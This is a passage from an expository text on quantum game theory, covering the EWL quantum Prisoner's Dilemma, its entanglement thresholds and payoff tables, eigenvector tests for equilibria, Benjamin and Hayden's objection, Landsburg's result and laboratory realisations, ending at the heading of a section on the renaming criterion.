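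Eisert and colleagues imposed this condition on the entangler. Without it, two players who both defect might end up in another cell, and the payoffs of the quantum game could not be compared with those of the original.

The same argument applies to superpositions of the two classical moves, which again act like independent tosses of a weighted coin. The scheme therefore contains the classical game with mixed strategies and is a proper extension in Bleiler's sense. Any new effect must come from moves that do not commute with σx.

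### The two-parameter set of moves

The 1999 paper does not allow every unitary move. It uses a set with two angles, θ from 0 to 180 degrees and φ from 0 to 90 degrees:

U(θ, φ) = cos(θ/2) cos φ I + i sin(θ/2) σx + i cos(θ/2) sin φ σz.

Setting both angles to zero gives C. Setting θ to 180 degrees gives D, and setting θ to 0 and φ to 90 degrees gives Q = iσz. Every move in the set has y = 0 in the general form wI + ixσx + iyσy + izσz, so the set leaves out iσy and every superposition that contains it.

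Eisert and colleagues wrote defection as iσy, so in their notation the missing move is iσx. The formula above follows *An introduction to quantum game theory* (Flitney and Abbott, 2002), which uses iσx for the flip. This change of axes can reverse the sign of a coefficient but does not affect any payoff against C, D or Q. Flitney and Abbott see no prior justification for leaving moves out, and the equilibrium depends on their omission.

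### What Q does to the outcome

Q has the same effect as cooperating unless the players' qubits are entangled. Entanglement changes its effect because σz and σx anticommute, meaning that swapping their order introduces a minus sign. Moving J past one player's Q therefore turns J into J†, and moving J† past Q turns it into J.

Suppose only player 1 uses Q and player 2 uses a classical move B. Then

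J†(Q⊗B)J = (Q⊗B)J², where J² = cos γ I⊗I + i sin γ σx⊗σx.

The two entangling steps now add up instead of cancelling. With probability cos²γ = 1 − s, the players get the result they would have got if player 1 had cooperated. With probability s, they get that result with both qubits flipped. If both players use Q, the two sign changes cancel, J† undoes J, and the measurement gives CC with certainty.

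Take D against Q. If Q counted as cooperation, the result would be DC, which pays the defector 5. With probability s both results flip to CD, which pays the defector nothing, so D earns 5 − 5s on average. The remaining entries follow in the same way. This table gives player 1's payoffs, and player 2's are the same with the roles exchanged:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: Q |
|---|---|---|---|
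| **Player 1: C** | 3 | 0 | 3 − 2s |
| **Player 1: D** | 5 | 1 | 5 − 5s |
| **Player 1: Q** | 3 − 2s | 5s | 3 |

In *Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert–Wilkens–Lewenstein quantum game*, Iqbal and Abbott (2026) derive formulas for all four outcome probabilities over the whole two-parameter set. The formulas reproduce these entries when the angles are those of C, D and Q.

### The thresholds at 1/5 and 2/5

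The best reply to C is always D, which earns 5. The best reply to D is never C, which earns 0, so no equilibrium in this table contains C. The other two columns depend on s. Against D, defecting earns 1 and Q earns 5s, so Q becomes the better reply once s exceeds 1/5. Against Q, defecting earns 5 − 5s and Q earns 3, so Q becomes the better reply once s exceeds 2/5. The pure equilibria are therefore:

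| Entanglement level | Pure equilibria | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| s below 1/5 | (D, D) | 1 each |
| s between 1/5 and 2/5 | (D, Q) and (Q, D) | 5 − 5s for D, 5s for Q |
| s above 2/5 | (Q, Q) | 3 each |

At each threshold the equilibria on either side coexist, and at least one player is indifferent.

When s is above 2/5, two players who both choose Q earn as much as they would from mutual cooperation, and neither gains by defecting. If one player defects against Q, both results flip with probability s, which leaves the defector with nothing and gives the opponent 5. In the classical game, defecting from mutual cooperation carries no such penalty.

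These are pure profiles, and the set also contains a continuum of moves between C, D and Q. To rule out a better reply among them, suppose a player uses wI + ixσx + izσz against Q. The expected payoff is

(3 − 2s)w² + (5 − 5s)x² + 3z².

The formula has no terms that mix w, x and z. The w and z parts of the move both contribute to the amplitude of CC, but one contribution is real and the other imaginary, so their squared magnitudes add. The x part leads to different cells. Since w² + x² + z² = 1, the payoff is a weighted average of what C, D and Q earn, so it cannot exceed the largest of the three. Against D the payoff is x² + 5sz², also a weighted average of the table entries. A superposed move therefore never beats the best of C, D and Q against either opponent, and the thresholds hold for the whole set.

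With maximal entanglement, the payoff against Q becomes w² + 3z², or cos²(θ/2)(3 sin²φ + cos²φ) in the angles of the 1999 paper. This payoff is at most 3 and reaches 3 only if w and x are zero, which means the move is Q itself. Mutual Q is therefore a strict equilibrium within the two-parameter set. The equilibrium disappears once the rules allow every unitary move, because a player can then earn 5 against Q with iσy, which the two-parameter set excludes.

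Eisert and colleagues state that mutual Q is also the only equilibrium in their set at s = 1. This is easy to confirm for the three-move table, even if the players may randomise. Playing D with probability 0.6 and Q otherwise earns 3.4, 2.6 and 1.2 against C, D and Q, while C earns 3, 0 and 1, so neither player has a reason to use C. With C removed, Q earns more than D against both remaining moves.

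### The range between the thresholds

Du, Li and colleagues give the same thresholds in *Experimental realization of quantum games on a quantum computer*. They use the angle γ instead of the s in the table above, so their thresholds are γ = arcsin√(1/5) and γ = arcsin√(2/5), or about 26.6 and 39.2 degrees. They call the range below the first threshold classical, the range between the two transitional, and the range above the second fully quantum.

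In the transitional range the game is symmetric, but each pure equilibrium favours one player. At s = 0.3, the player who defects earns 3.5 and the player who uses Q earns 1.5. In *Phase-transition-like Behavior of Quantum Games*, Du, Li and colleagues worry that both players will be tempted to take the better role, so that both defect and earn 1. Coordination is a real problem, but mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect earns 1.5 by using Q instead of 1 by defecting.

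The game in the table also has a symmetric equilibrium in this range if the players may randomise. If each defects with probability 2 − 5s and otherwise uses Q, both moves give the same expected payoff. At s = 0.3, each player defects half the time and expects 2.25. As s rises from 1/5 to 2/5, the expected payoff in this mixed equilibrium rises continuously from 1 to 3. In the pure equilibria, by contrast, the defector's payoff jumps from 1 to 4 at the first threshold, and the payoff of the player using Q jumps from 2 to 3 at the second. Du and colleagues compare these jumps to phase transitions in physics, where a small change in a parameter can make a different state the one with the lowest energy, much as a small change in s can make a different move the best reply.

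The thresholds depend on the payoffs. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. Against D, playing D earns P and playing Q earns S + (T − S)s. Against Q, playing D earns T − (T − S)s and playing Q earns R. Du and colleagues use these payoffs to show that mutual defection is an equilibrium for s up to (P − S)/(T − S), and mutual Q is an equilibrium for s at or above (T − R)/(T − S).

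If R + P is less than T + S, as with the usual payoffs, the unequal equilibria fill a gap between the two ranges. Raising P from 1 to 2 makes R + P equal to T + S and puts both thresholds at 2/5. With R = 3, P = 2, T = 4 and S = 0, the ranges overlap, because mutual Q is an equilibrium from s = 1/4 and mutual defection remains one until s = 1/2. In the overlap, the players could still settle on mutual defection, the worse equilibrium. T is greater than R in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the threshold for mutual Q is always above zero and the new equilibrium needs some entanglement, though never the maximum.

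Hebdon and Koh (2026) report a similar result for the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game with more players in which each member of a group decides whether to give up some of their own payoff to secure a benefit for all. In *Entanglement in the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma*, they vary the entanglement in an EWL version of the game and find that symmetric equilibria do not require maximal entanglement.

### When only one player has quantum moves

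If one player may use the whole two-parameter set and the other only classical moves, the quantum player has a large advantage. Eisert and colleagues give this player a "miracle move", M = (iσx + iσz)/√2. Apart from a factor of i, which doesn't affect the outcome, this is the Hadamard move that wins Meyer's coin game. At maximal entanglement it produces DC and DD with equal probability, whether the opponent cooperates or defects. The expected payoffs are 3 for the quantum player and ½ for the classical player.

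The quantum player can guarantee less with less entanglement, and at s = 0 the guarantee is 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Below s = 1/5, the player guarantees the most by defecting. Q also becomes the better reply to D in the symmetric game at s = 1/5.

M works only against a classical opponent. An opponent who plays Q against M gets 4, and the player using M gets 1.5.

### Could a referee run the game without qubits?

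For the three moves C, D and Q, a referee could use a written rule. Each player announces a move, and Q counts as C. If exactly one player has announced Q, the referee reverses both results with probability s. The payoffs are those in the table above, so the thresholds are the same. *Playing Prisoner's Dilemma with Quantum Rules* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2002) compares the entanglement to a contract between the players. The written rule can be read as such a contract, because it penalises defection against Q. It is also the kind of change to the rules that van Enk and Pike object to.

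Eisert and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that the players could telephone their angles to a judge, who would compute the four probabilities and draw a result. But they replied that the judge would need four real numbers, while in the quantum game each player only has to hand over a qubit. This argument is about how much the players must communicate, and it has little force for a game with three moves, where each player only needs to send one of three words.

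They also argued that no local hidden-variable model, in which the particles carry predetermined results, could reproduce the probabilities. If so, the EWL scheme would differ from the Marinatto-Weber scheme, whose payoffs a referee can reproduce with two hidden pennies. But tests of such models normally measure the particles separately, while here the referee brings the qubits together to apply J† before measuring them, and the judge on the telephone is not bound by locality anyway.

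### Laboratory versions

Du and colleagues ran the game at room temperature using nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses radio pulses to control the spins of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field. Their qubits were two hydrogen nuclei in cytosine, a DNA base, in which deuterium replaced some of the other hydrogen.

An NMR machine measures many molecules at once and cannot put them all in the pure state |CC⟩. Du and colleagues instead prepared an "effective pure state", which behaves the same way in the experiment. They then let the natural coupling between the two spins entangle them. The longer they waited, the larger γ became, and full entanglement took about 70 milliseconds. They applied the players' moves with radio pulses, then used a second period of coupling to undo the entanglement.

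They repeated this at nineteen angles, from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of 5. At the six angles up to 25 degrees, they applied D to both qubits. At 30 and 35 degrees, they applied D to one qubit and Q to the other, testing both arrangements. At the remaining eleven angles, they applied Q to both.

Du and colleagues used nine different pulse sequences to reconstruct the final quantum state, rather than reading out a single result such as CC. They then calculated the probability of each cell from that state, and the payoffs from those probabilities. The payoffs followed the predicted pattern, including the jumps, with a relative error below 8 percent. They attribute the error mainly to an uneven magnetic field, imperfect pulses and drift during the measurements. Each run took less than 300 milliseconds, well within the roughly three seconds for which the spins kept their quantum state.

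The experiment confirms that the apparatus produces the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts for these moves. It does not test how people choose, because Du and colleagues calculated the equilibrium first and then set the pulses to match. They also did not test deviations from the equilibrium. At 45 degrees, for example, a player who defects against Q should earn 2.5 instead of 3, but the team applied only Q at that angle.

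A later experiment with photons did include deviations. Prevedel, Stefanov and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental realization of a quantum game on a one-way quantum computer*, gave each player four moves (C, D, Q and the move halfway between C and Q) and measured the payoffs for all sixteen pairs. Against Q at maximal entanglement, these moves should earn 1, 0, 3 and 2. They report that the measured payoffs agreed well with the predicted ones.

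The experiment used four entangled photons. Measuring two of them in chosen directions applied the players' moves, and the other two gave the result. The four-photon state had a fidelity of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect copy of the intended state. That is above 0.5, the most a state can reach without entanglement among all four photons, but it left visible errors in some of the payoffs. The apparatus also could not produce arbitrary moves between C and D, so the experiment tested only some of the moves in the two-parameter set.

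Prevedel and colleagues stress that their photons' entanglement can always be described as pure, unlike entanglement in NMR experiments. Khan and colleagues also list the lack of pure starting states as a limit of NMR, and they see no promising way to extend it to many qubits or connect it to quantum communication.

### Other symmetric games without the disentangling step

The EWL scheme makes cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma by adding the move Q, excluding the move iσy, and undoing the entanglement at the end. *Quantum Game Theory Based on the Schmidt Decomposition* (Ichikawa, Tsutsui and Cheon, 2007) studies a scheme that allows any unitary move and doesn't undo the entanglement. The scheme uses the theorem that any pure state of two qubits can be reached from cos(γ/2)|00⟩ + sin(γ/2)|11⟩, for some γ, by operations on each qubit separately. The referee sets γ, each player applies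 a move to their own qubit, and the referee measures the qubits. At γ = 0, this is the classical game with mixed strategies.

Let β = sin²(γ/2) be the weight of |11⟩. For the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the pure equilibria of the Marinatto-Weber scheme reappear with the same thresholds, β = 1/3 and β = 2/3, even though the players can now use any unitary move.

The larger set of moves adds a symmetric equilibrium between β = 1/5 and β = 4/5, which pays each player 5.5 sin γ − 3, or at most 2.5. The players reach it only if the phases they choose add up to 180 degrees, which they cannot arrange without communicating. Ichikawa and colleagues assume that each "fair-minded" player contributes half. They conclude that no level of entanglement resolves the dilemma, although in the middle of the range it becomes a problem of choosing between equilibria, as in the Battle of the Sexes.

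They find little improvement in other games either:

- In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would like to keep going while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both. The two equilibria in which one player gives way remain at every γ, and the players prefer different ones except at maximal entanglement, where the payoffs tie.
- The Battle of the Sexes has the same difficulty at every γ, after a relabelling that turns it into a symmetric game.
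- In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by cooperating, but hunting alone is safer if the other might not cooperate. Both pure equilibria remain at every γ. For some payoffs, a suitable γ makes cooperating safer on average than hunting alone.

The improvement in the Stag Hunt depends on how one measures safety. Ichikawa and colleagues obtain it by assuming that the opponent is equally likely to use each of three equilibrium strategies. When they average over all the opponent's possible moves instead, hunting alone remains safer, as in the classical game.

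They attribute the more favourable results of other schemes to restrictions on the players' moves, which can remove all but one of several competing equilibria. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lack of a disentangling step also matters. At maximal entanglement, each individual qubit is measured as C half the time, whatever move its player makes, so CC is exactly as likely as DD, and CD as likely as DC. No pair of moves can therefore give both players more than 2.5, whereas in the EWL scheme the players get 3 each when both play Q.

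## Checking a pair against every quantum move, and why pure equilibria then vanish

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual Q is an equilibrium only if the rules leave out iσy. If the rules allow every unitary move, each player has a three-dimensional continuum of possible deviations, which can't be tried one at a time. But the payoffs have a simple form, so checking whether a pair is an equilibrium only requires finding the largest of four numbers for each player.

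### The eigenvector test

Player 1's move has the form wI + ixσx + iyσy + izσz, where w, x, y and z are real numbers whose squares sum to one. The vector u = (w, x, y, z) is therefore a unit vector in four dimensions. The basic moves lie along the axes: C is (1, 0, 0, 0), D is (0, 1, 0, 0), iσy is (0, 0, 1, 0) and Q is (0, 0, 0, 1). The vectors u and −u represent the same move.

Now fix player 2's move. Every step of the EWL scheme acts linearly, so each of the four final amplitudes is a sum of w, x, y and z with fixed coefficients. If player 2 plays D, for example, the amplitudes are:

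- CC: −y sin γ
- CD: iw − z cos γ
- DC: iz sin γ
- DD: −x − iy cos γ

With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, player 1 then expects

3sy² + 5sz² + x² + (1 − s)y² = x² + (1 + 2s)y² + 5sz².

An expression like this, in which every term is a product of two components, is called a quadratic form. Ferraris and Umanità show that player 1's payoff is a quadratic form for every two-by-two game, every entanglement level and every opposing move v. It can be written uᵀP(v)u, where P(v) is a four-by-four matrix that depends on v.

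An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. A real symmetric four-by-four matrix has four perpendicular eigenvectors. The payoff is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of u along those four directions, so it cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue. The best reply to v is therefore the top eigenvector of P(v), the one with the largest eigenvalue, and its payoff is that eigenvalue.

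A pair of moves (u*, v*) is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when u* is a top eigenvector of player 1's matrix P₁(v*) and v* is a top eigenvector of player 2's matrix P₂(u*). Du and colleagues had used the same test to study the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The eigenvalues also show whether an equilibrium is strict. Landsburg (2011), in *Nash Equilibria in Quantum Games*, notes that a player's best replies are always the intersection of the unit sphere with a linear subspace. If the largest eigenvalue occurs once, the subspace is a line and the best reply is unique. If it occurs twice, the best replies form a circle. An equilibrium is strict only if each player's largest eigenvalue occurs once.

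The formula that Ferraris and Umanità give for P(v) can produce imaginary entries off the diagonal. These cancel in every payoff, because w, x, y and z are real, but they change the eigenvalues. Against Q with no entanglement, for example, the largest eigenvalue of their matrix is 10, although no payoff in the game exceeds 5. The test works if one keeps only the real part of the matrix. Du and colleagues use a real symmetric matrix, so the problem doesn't arise.

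### The Prisoner's Dilemma with all four basic moves

For each of the four basic moves the real matrix is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are simply the payoffs that C, D, iσy and Q earn against that move. This table gives player 1's payoffs, and player 2's are the same with the roles exchanged:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: iσy | Player 2: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 3 | 0 | 5s | 3 − 2s |
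| **Player 1: D** | 5 | 1 | 1 + 2s | 5 − 5s |
| **Player 1: iσy** | 5 − 5s | 1 + 2s | 1 | 5 |
| **Player 1: Q** | 3 − 2s | 5s | 0 | 3 |

Applying Q and then D to a qubit gives the new move, iσy, so the referee's written rule for three moves extends to four. Q counts as C, and iσy counts as D. If exactly one player has used Q or iσy, the referee reverses both results with probability s. If both have, the referee leaves the results unchanged.

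This is why iσy defeats Q. Unlike D, it carries no risk of reversal, so the result is an ordinary one-sided defection. The defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0 at every entanglement level, so mutual Q is never an equilibrium.

Mutual defection, the classical equilibrium, is also no longer an equilibrium with any entanglement (s > 0). Against D, switching from D to iσy raises a player's payoff from 1 to 1 + 2s, because the result changes from DD to CC with probability s. In the two-parameter set, however, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until s = 1/5.

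The best replies are as follows:

| Opponent plays | Best reply for s below 1/3 | Best reply for s above 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| C | D, earning 5 | D, earning 5 |
| D | iσy, earning 1 + 2s | Q, earning 5s |
| iσy | D, earning 1 + 2s | C, earning 5s |
| Q | iσy, earning 5 | iσy, earning 5 |

When s is below 1/3, D and iσy are best replies to each other, so a pair in which one player uses D and the other uses iσy is an equilibrium. It is strict if s is also above zero. Each player earns 1 + 2s. At s = 1/3 the pair is still an equilibrium, but Q earns as much against D as iσy does.

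Above 1/3, the best replies form a cycle. D is the best reply to C, Q to D, iσy to Q, and C to iσy. No two basic moves are best replies to each other, so none of the sixteen pairs in the table is an equilibrium.

In these equilibria, a player can earn at most 5/3, at s = 1/3. With the smaller set of moves, both players could earn 3. Du and colleagues remark that a larger set of moves does not necessarily improve the game, and here it leaves both players worse off.

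### Moves that combine the basic ones

The table covers only pairs of basic moves. To see how the test deals with others, suppose player 2 plays cos ν D + sin ν iσy for some angle ν. Player 1's expected payoff is

(1 + 2s)(x sin ν + y cos ν)² + (x cos ν − y sin ν)² + 5s(w sin ν + z cos ν)².

The three brackets are the components of u along three perpendicular directions. The fourth direction, w cos ν − z sin ν, gives a payoff of 0. The eigenvalues are therefore 1 + 2s, 1, 5s and 0, the same as against D, and do not depend on ν.

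For s below 1/3, the largest payoff is 1 + 2s, which the move sin ν D + cos ν iσy achieves. Player 2's current move is already the best reply to it. Every angle ν therefore gives an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, each with a payoff of 1 + 2s for both players. This agrees with the result of Du and colleagues for the full set of unitary moves, after accounting for their use of iσy instead of iσx for defection.

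Having so many equilibria creates a mild coordination problem. If the players use angles μ and ν, each expects 1 + 2s sin²(μ + ν), so they need their angles to add up to 90 or 270 degrees. They could each choose 45 degrees, which treats them alike, but 135 degrees each works just as well. If one chooses 45 and the other 135, both earn only 1, as they would from mutual defection. Within this family, therefore, failing to coordinate never leaves them worse off than in the classical game.

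For s above 1/3, the largest eigenvalue is 5s instead, and the best reply is sin ν C + cos ν Q. The best reply to that is sin ν D − cos ν iσy, which earns 5. Two more best replies lead back to the starting move. Every combination of D and iσy, and every combination of C and Q, belongs to a four-step cycle of this kind.

The remaining moves, such as an equal superposition of C and D, draw on both groups at once. Du and colleagues say that no pair of moves is a pure equilibrium above the threshold, but they print the argument only for the moves in these circles and say that the rest "can be proved". *On Nash Equilibria in Eisert-Lewenstein-Wilkens Game* (Bolonek-Lasoń and Kosiński, 2015) proves the full claim at maximal entanglement for the usual payoffs. At entanglement levels between 1/3 and 1, the claim for moves that draw on both groups rests only on Du and colleagues' statement.

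The proof by Bolonek-Lasoń and Kosiński uses the fact that, at maximal entanglement, the outcome does not change if player 1 combines their move with some operation and player 2 combines theirs with a matching operation that cancels it. Any pair of moves is therefore equivalent to one in which player 2 plays C. Player 1's only best reply to C is D, which earns 5, but player 2's best reply to D is Q, not C, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Player 1 cannot do better by randomising against C, so the argument also rules out equilibria in which only one player randomises.

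### How the threshold depends on the payoffs

Let R, S, T and P again be the payoffs for mutual cooperation, cooperating alone, defecting alone and mutual defection. Against D, the move iσy earns P + (R − P)s and Q earns S + (T − S)s. Setting these equal gives Du and colleagues' general threshold,

s = (P − S) / (P − S + T − R).

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, P is greater than S and T is greater than R, so the threshold always lies strictly between 0 and 1. It depends on how much a player loses by cooperating against a defector, compared with how much a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. With R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 2.1, defecting against a cooperator gains only 0.1, and the threshold rises to about 0.91. Just below it, each player earns about 1.9 in equilibrium, nearly the 2 they would earn from mutual cooperation. Lowering T toward R brings the threshold as close to 1 as one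 likes.

If the two players have different payoffs, each has their own threshold, and the pair of D and iσy stops being an equilibrium at the lower one. Numerical studies of asymmetric versions of the game also find such thresholds. *Some Topics in Quantum Games* (Avishai, 2013) finds a critical angle γ, below maximal entanglement, beyond which one such game has no pure equilibrium. As γ increases towards this angle, the equilibrium payoffs rise from those of mutual defection towards those of mutual cooperation. *Characterizing the Nash equilibria of a three-player Bayesian quantum game* (2017) reports a critical γ of about 1.15 radians (66 degrees) for an asymmetric two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

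### Benjamin and Hayden's objection

The problem with mutual Q emerged soon after the 1999 paper, in which Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein wrote that it "proves to be sufficient" to consider their two-parameter set. Benjamin and Hayden (2001) replied in their *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"* that this was a mistake, because the game has completely different properties when the players may use every unitary move.

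Their argument relies on the fact that, in the maximally entangled state (|CC⟩ + i|DD⟩)/√2, anything player 1 does to their own qubit has exactly the same effect on the pair as some operation by player 2 on the other qubit. For instance, player 1 playing D leaves the pair in the same state as player 2 playing iσy, and player 1 playing Q leaves it in the same state as player 2 playing Q.

Suppose player 1 chooses a move X, and let Y be the operation by player 2 that has the same effect. The best reply works in two steps:

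1. Player 2 applies the inverse of Y, which returns the pair to its starting state as though player 1 had done nothing.
2. Player 2 then applies D, and the final measurement gives CD with certainty.

Player 2 earns 5 and player 1 earns nothing. The two operations together form a single unitary move, so the players do not need to apply them separately. Against Q, that move is iσy.

Player 1 can do the same to player 2. At any pair of moves, at least one player earns less than 5 and could earn 5 by switching, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. There are equilibria if the players randomise. Meyer had already shown that games with pure quantum strategies need not have an equilibrium, and this is a clear example in the best-known quantum game.

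Benjamin and Hayden also doubted that anything could justify the smaller set, because it isn't closed under composition, so two permitted moves in a row can amount to a forbidden one. For example, D and Q are both permitted, but performing one after the other produces the forbidden move that defeats Q. A limit on the players' equipment would not normally rule out that move, since a player who can perform D and Q separately can also perform them in succession.

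Eisert and colleagues accepted the facts but, as *Investigations in quantum games using EPR-type set-ups* recounts, answered that they only needed to exhibit one set of moves for which mutual Q is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and that their set does this. That is a fair defence of an existence claim, but it doesn't show that quantum mechanics as such lets the prisoners escape their dilemma, because the escape depends on a rule that forbids one particular move.

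### An outcome that is best for both

Landsburg turned the objection into a general result about two-by-two games. He represents the moves as unit quaternions, which are numbers with four real components that multiply in the same way as unitary moves combine when applied in sequence. At maximal entanglement, if player 1 plays p and player 2 plays q, the outcome depends only on the product pq. The squares of the product's four components are the probabilities of the four cells of the payoff table.

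Player 2 can therefore produce any desired probabilities for any p. They choose a quaternion r whose squared components are those probabilities and play q = p⁻¹r, which makes the product pq equal to r. Player 1 can do the same for any q by playing p = rq⁻¹.

In a pure equilibrium, each player must therefore be earning their highest payoff in the table, because otherwise they would switch moves to force the cell that pays it. This is possible only if some cell is best for both players. If there is such a cell, the pair of classical moves that leads to it is an equilibrium, since neither player could earn more. Landsburg concludes that pure equilibria in these games are "both rare and uninteresting".

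The condition is easy to check against the classical table:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's best cell is (D, C) and player 2's is (C, D).
- In matching pennies, one player's best cells are the other's worst.
- In the Battle of the Sexes, Alice's best cell is (O, O) and Bob's is (T, T).

None of these games has a pure equilibrium at maximal entanglement. The classical Battle of the Sexes has two strict pure equilibria, so here the quantum extension removes both.

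A game in which the players' interests coincide does meet the condition. One example is a Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Mutual cooperation pays both players the most they can get, and it remains an equilibrium at every entanglement level. Mutual D, which pays each player only 2, is also an equilibrium of the classical game. Any entanglement removes this second equilibrium, because iσy earns 2 + 2s against D.

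In its place, the pair of D and iσy becomes an equilibrium, and in this game it remains one up to s = 1. Q earns only 3s against D, which is always less than 2 + 2s. The equilibrium payoff rises steadily from 2 to 4, and at maximal entanglement the pair leads to CC with certainty.

At that point every pure equilibrium of the game pays both players 4, so they no longer risk settling on the worse classical equilibrium. But they still have to coordinate, because each move of player 1 now has a matching move by player 2 that leads to CC, and there are infinitely many such pairs. If one player plays C, expecting C, while the other plays iσy, expecting D, the first earns 3 and the second earns 0.

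Iqbal and Abbott study another game with common interests, in which both players earn more when their measured results agree. They find a symmetric pure equilibrium that holds at every entanglement level against all unitary moves. Each player's move gives equal weight to flipping the qubit and not flipping it. Without entanglement, the results agree half the time, like two separate coin tosses. With entanglement, they agree with probability (1 + sin γ)/2, which reaches 1 at maximal entanglement. The equilibrium is never strict, because other moves do just as well against it.

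Some writers state the condition in terms of Pareto efficiency, which is not quite right. Avishai states in the abstract that if the classical game has a pure equilibrium that isn't Pareto efficient, the maximally entangled game has no pure equilibrium. This is true when the classical game has only one equilibrium. A cell that was best for both players would be efficient and would also be a classical equilibrium, so no such cell can exist if the only equilibrium is inefficient. The claim fails for the Stag Hunt, which has two pure equilibria. One of them, mutual D, is inefficient, yet the quantum game has pure equilibria.

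Whether the quantum game has a pure equilibrium depends on whether the same cell is best for both players. A Pareto efficient classical equilibrium does not guarantee one. *Characterizing the Nash equilibria of a three-player Bayesian quantum game* finds a pure equilibrium at maximal entanglement in a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma known as the DA's brother game, and attributes it to the Pareto efficiency of the classical equilibrium. But both classical equilibria of the Battle of the Sexes are also Pareto efficient, and neither remains an equilibrium in the quantum game.

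### Why weaker entanglement leaves room for equilibria

Below maximal entanglement, the players cannot fully undo each other's moves. *Some properties of maximally entangled ELW game* (2012) explains that whether every move has a perfect counter depends on the size of the set of move pairs that leave the shared starting state unchanged. At maximal entanglement, this set is as large as the set of unitary moves, so player 2 can cancel any move by player 1. At any lower level, only a one-parameter family of pairs remains, consisting of combinations of C and Q.

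A player can thus cancel Q completely at any entanglement level by also playing Q. But against D, the probability of CC is sy², so no reply can restore CC with a probability above s. The pair of D and iσy can therefore be stable when s is small. Each player would prefer a one-sided defection in their own favour, but can achieve it with probability at most s.

At maximal entanglement, a game has no pure equilibrium if no cell is best for both players, regardless of the exact payoffs. At lower levels of entanglement, such a game may still have one, and checking requires comparing eigenvalues that depend on the payoffs.

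### Games with more strategies or more players

The result at maximal entanglement does not depend on having only two strategies each. In a game with N strategies, each player can hold a quantum system with N distinguishable states instead of a qubit, and apply any unitary operation to it. Benjamin and Hayden note that if the two systems are in the state

(|1⟩|1⟩ + |2⟩|2⟩ + … + |N⟩|N⟩)/√N,

then applying an operation U to the first has the same effect as applying its transpose, the matrix with rows and columns exchanged, to the second. The transpose of a unitary operation is also unitary, so the second player can always undo what the first has done.

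*Quantum two-players games, Entanglement and Nash equilibria* (Bolonek-Lasoń, 2014) gives a more general proof that uses neither the payoff table nor the way the referee entangles the systems. The amplitudes of the starting state form an N-by-N matrix F. If the state is maximally entangled, √N times F is a unitary matrix, and we can use it to find the move by player 2 that cancels any given move by player 1, leaving the starting state unchanged.

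Under maximal entanglement, player 2 can cancel player 1's move and then reproduce the result of any pair of moves. These include the classical moves, so player 2 can force any cell of the table with certainty. As before, a pure equilibrium requires a cell that gives both players their highest payoff. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no pure equilibrium classically, and maximal entanglement doesn't give it one.

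These larger games can be set up in more ways. When each player has two strategies, the entangling step has a single parameter, γ. With N strategies each, Bolonek-Lasoń counts N(N − 1)/2 parameters, so a three-strategy game has three. *General quantum two-players games, their gate operators and Nash equilibria* (2015) works out which settings give maximal entanglement in the three-strategy case and also examines some settings that do not.

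These proofs assume that the quantum game contains the classical strategies. Avishai's version of a game with three choices does not contain them, so a player may not be able to force every classical cell as a result.

Pure quantum equilibria can exist in games with more than two players. In *Multi-Player Quantum Games*, Benjamin and Hayden find them in a three-player dilemma and in a four-player minority game, where players gain by being in the minority, but not in the three-player minority game. The equilibria they find are far better for the players than the classical ones. The argument that rules out pure equilibria for two players doesn't extend to three or more, because it depends on one player being able to cancel everything the others have done.

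### Searching by computer

For games less symmetric than the Prisoner's Dilemma, the eigenvectors are rarely as simple as those above, so researchers look for equilibria numerically. Avishai's method replaces the continuum of moves with a mesh of points. For each point on one player's mesh, the program finds the other player's best response, then it repeats this with the players swapped. The equilibria are the points where the two best-response functions intersect.

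The number of pairs to check in a plain search grows quickly. A unitary move has three free angles, so a mesh with 50 values for each angle contains 125,000 moves per player and more than 15 billion pairs. The eigenvector test needs only 125,000 checks, one for each of player 2's moves. For each move, a program calculates player 1's best reply directly from a four-by-four matrix, then calculates player 2's best reply to that and checks whether it matches the original move.

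The program can miss an equilibrium in two ways. First, the equilibrium may lie between the points of the mesh, so the program has to accept a return close to the starting point and then refine it. Second, if the largest eigenvalue occurs more than once, there are many best replies, and a standard routine supplies only some of them. A program that follows only one could miss the equilibrium that Iqbal and Abbott found.

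Zawadzki's master's thesis, *Nash equilibria searching and analysis in quantum games* (2022), compares such numerical methods with symbolic ones, which manipulate the formulas themselves. Its algorithms for the EWL scheme find best responses, pure equilibria, and best-response cycles like the one through C, D, Q and iσy. Symbolic results are exact and can hold for all values of γ at once, but the expressions contain many trigonometric functions and grow exponentially with the number of players.

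## Which sets of quantum moves extend the same game

At maximal entanglement, the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma has a single pure equilibrium, with a payoff of 3 for each player, if players may use only the 1999 two-parameter set of moves. If they may use every unitary move, it has no pure equilibrium. Calling one version "the" quantum version of a game therefore requires a reason for choosing its set of moves.

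The obvious physical choice is to allow everything a player could do to a qubit. With this full set, a pure equilibrium at maximal entanglement requires a cell in the payoff table that is best for both players. Frąckiewicz, Szopa and colleagues have looked for smaller sets that are not arbitrary, by requiring that the quantum game not depend on how the classical game is written down.

### The renaming criterion

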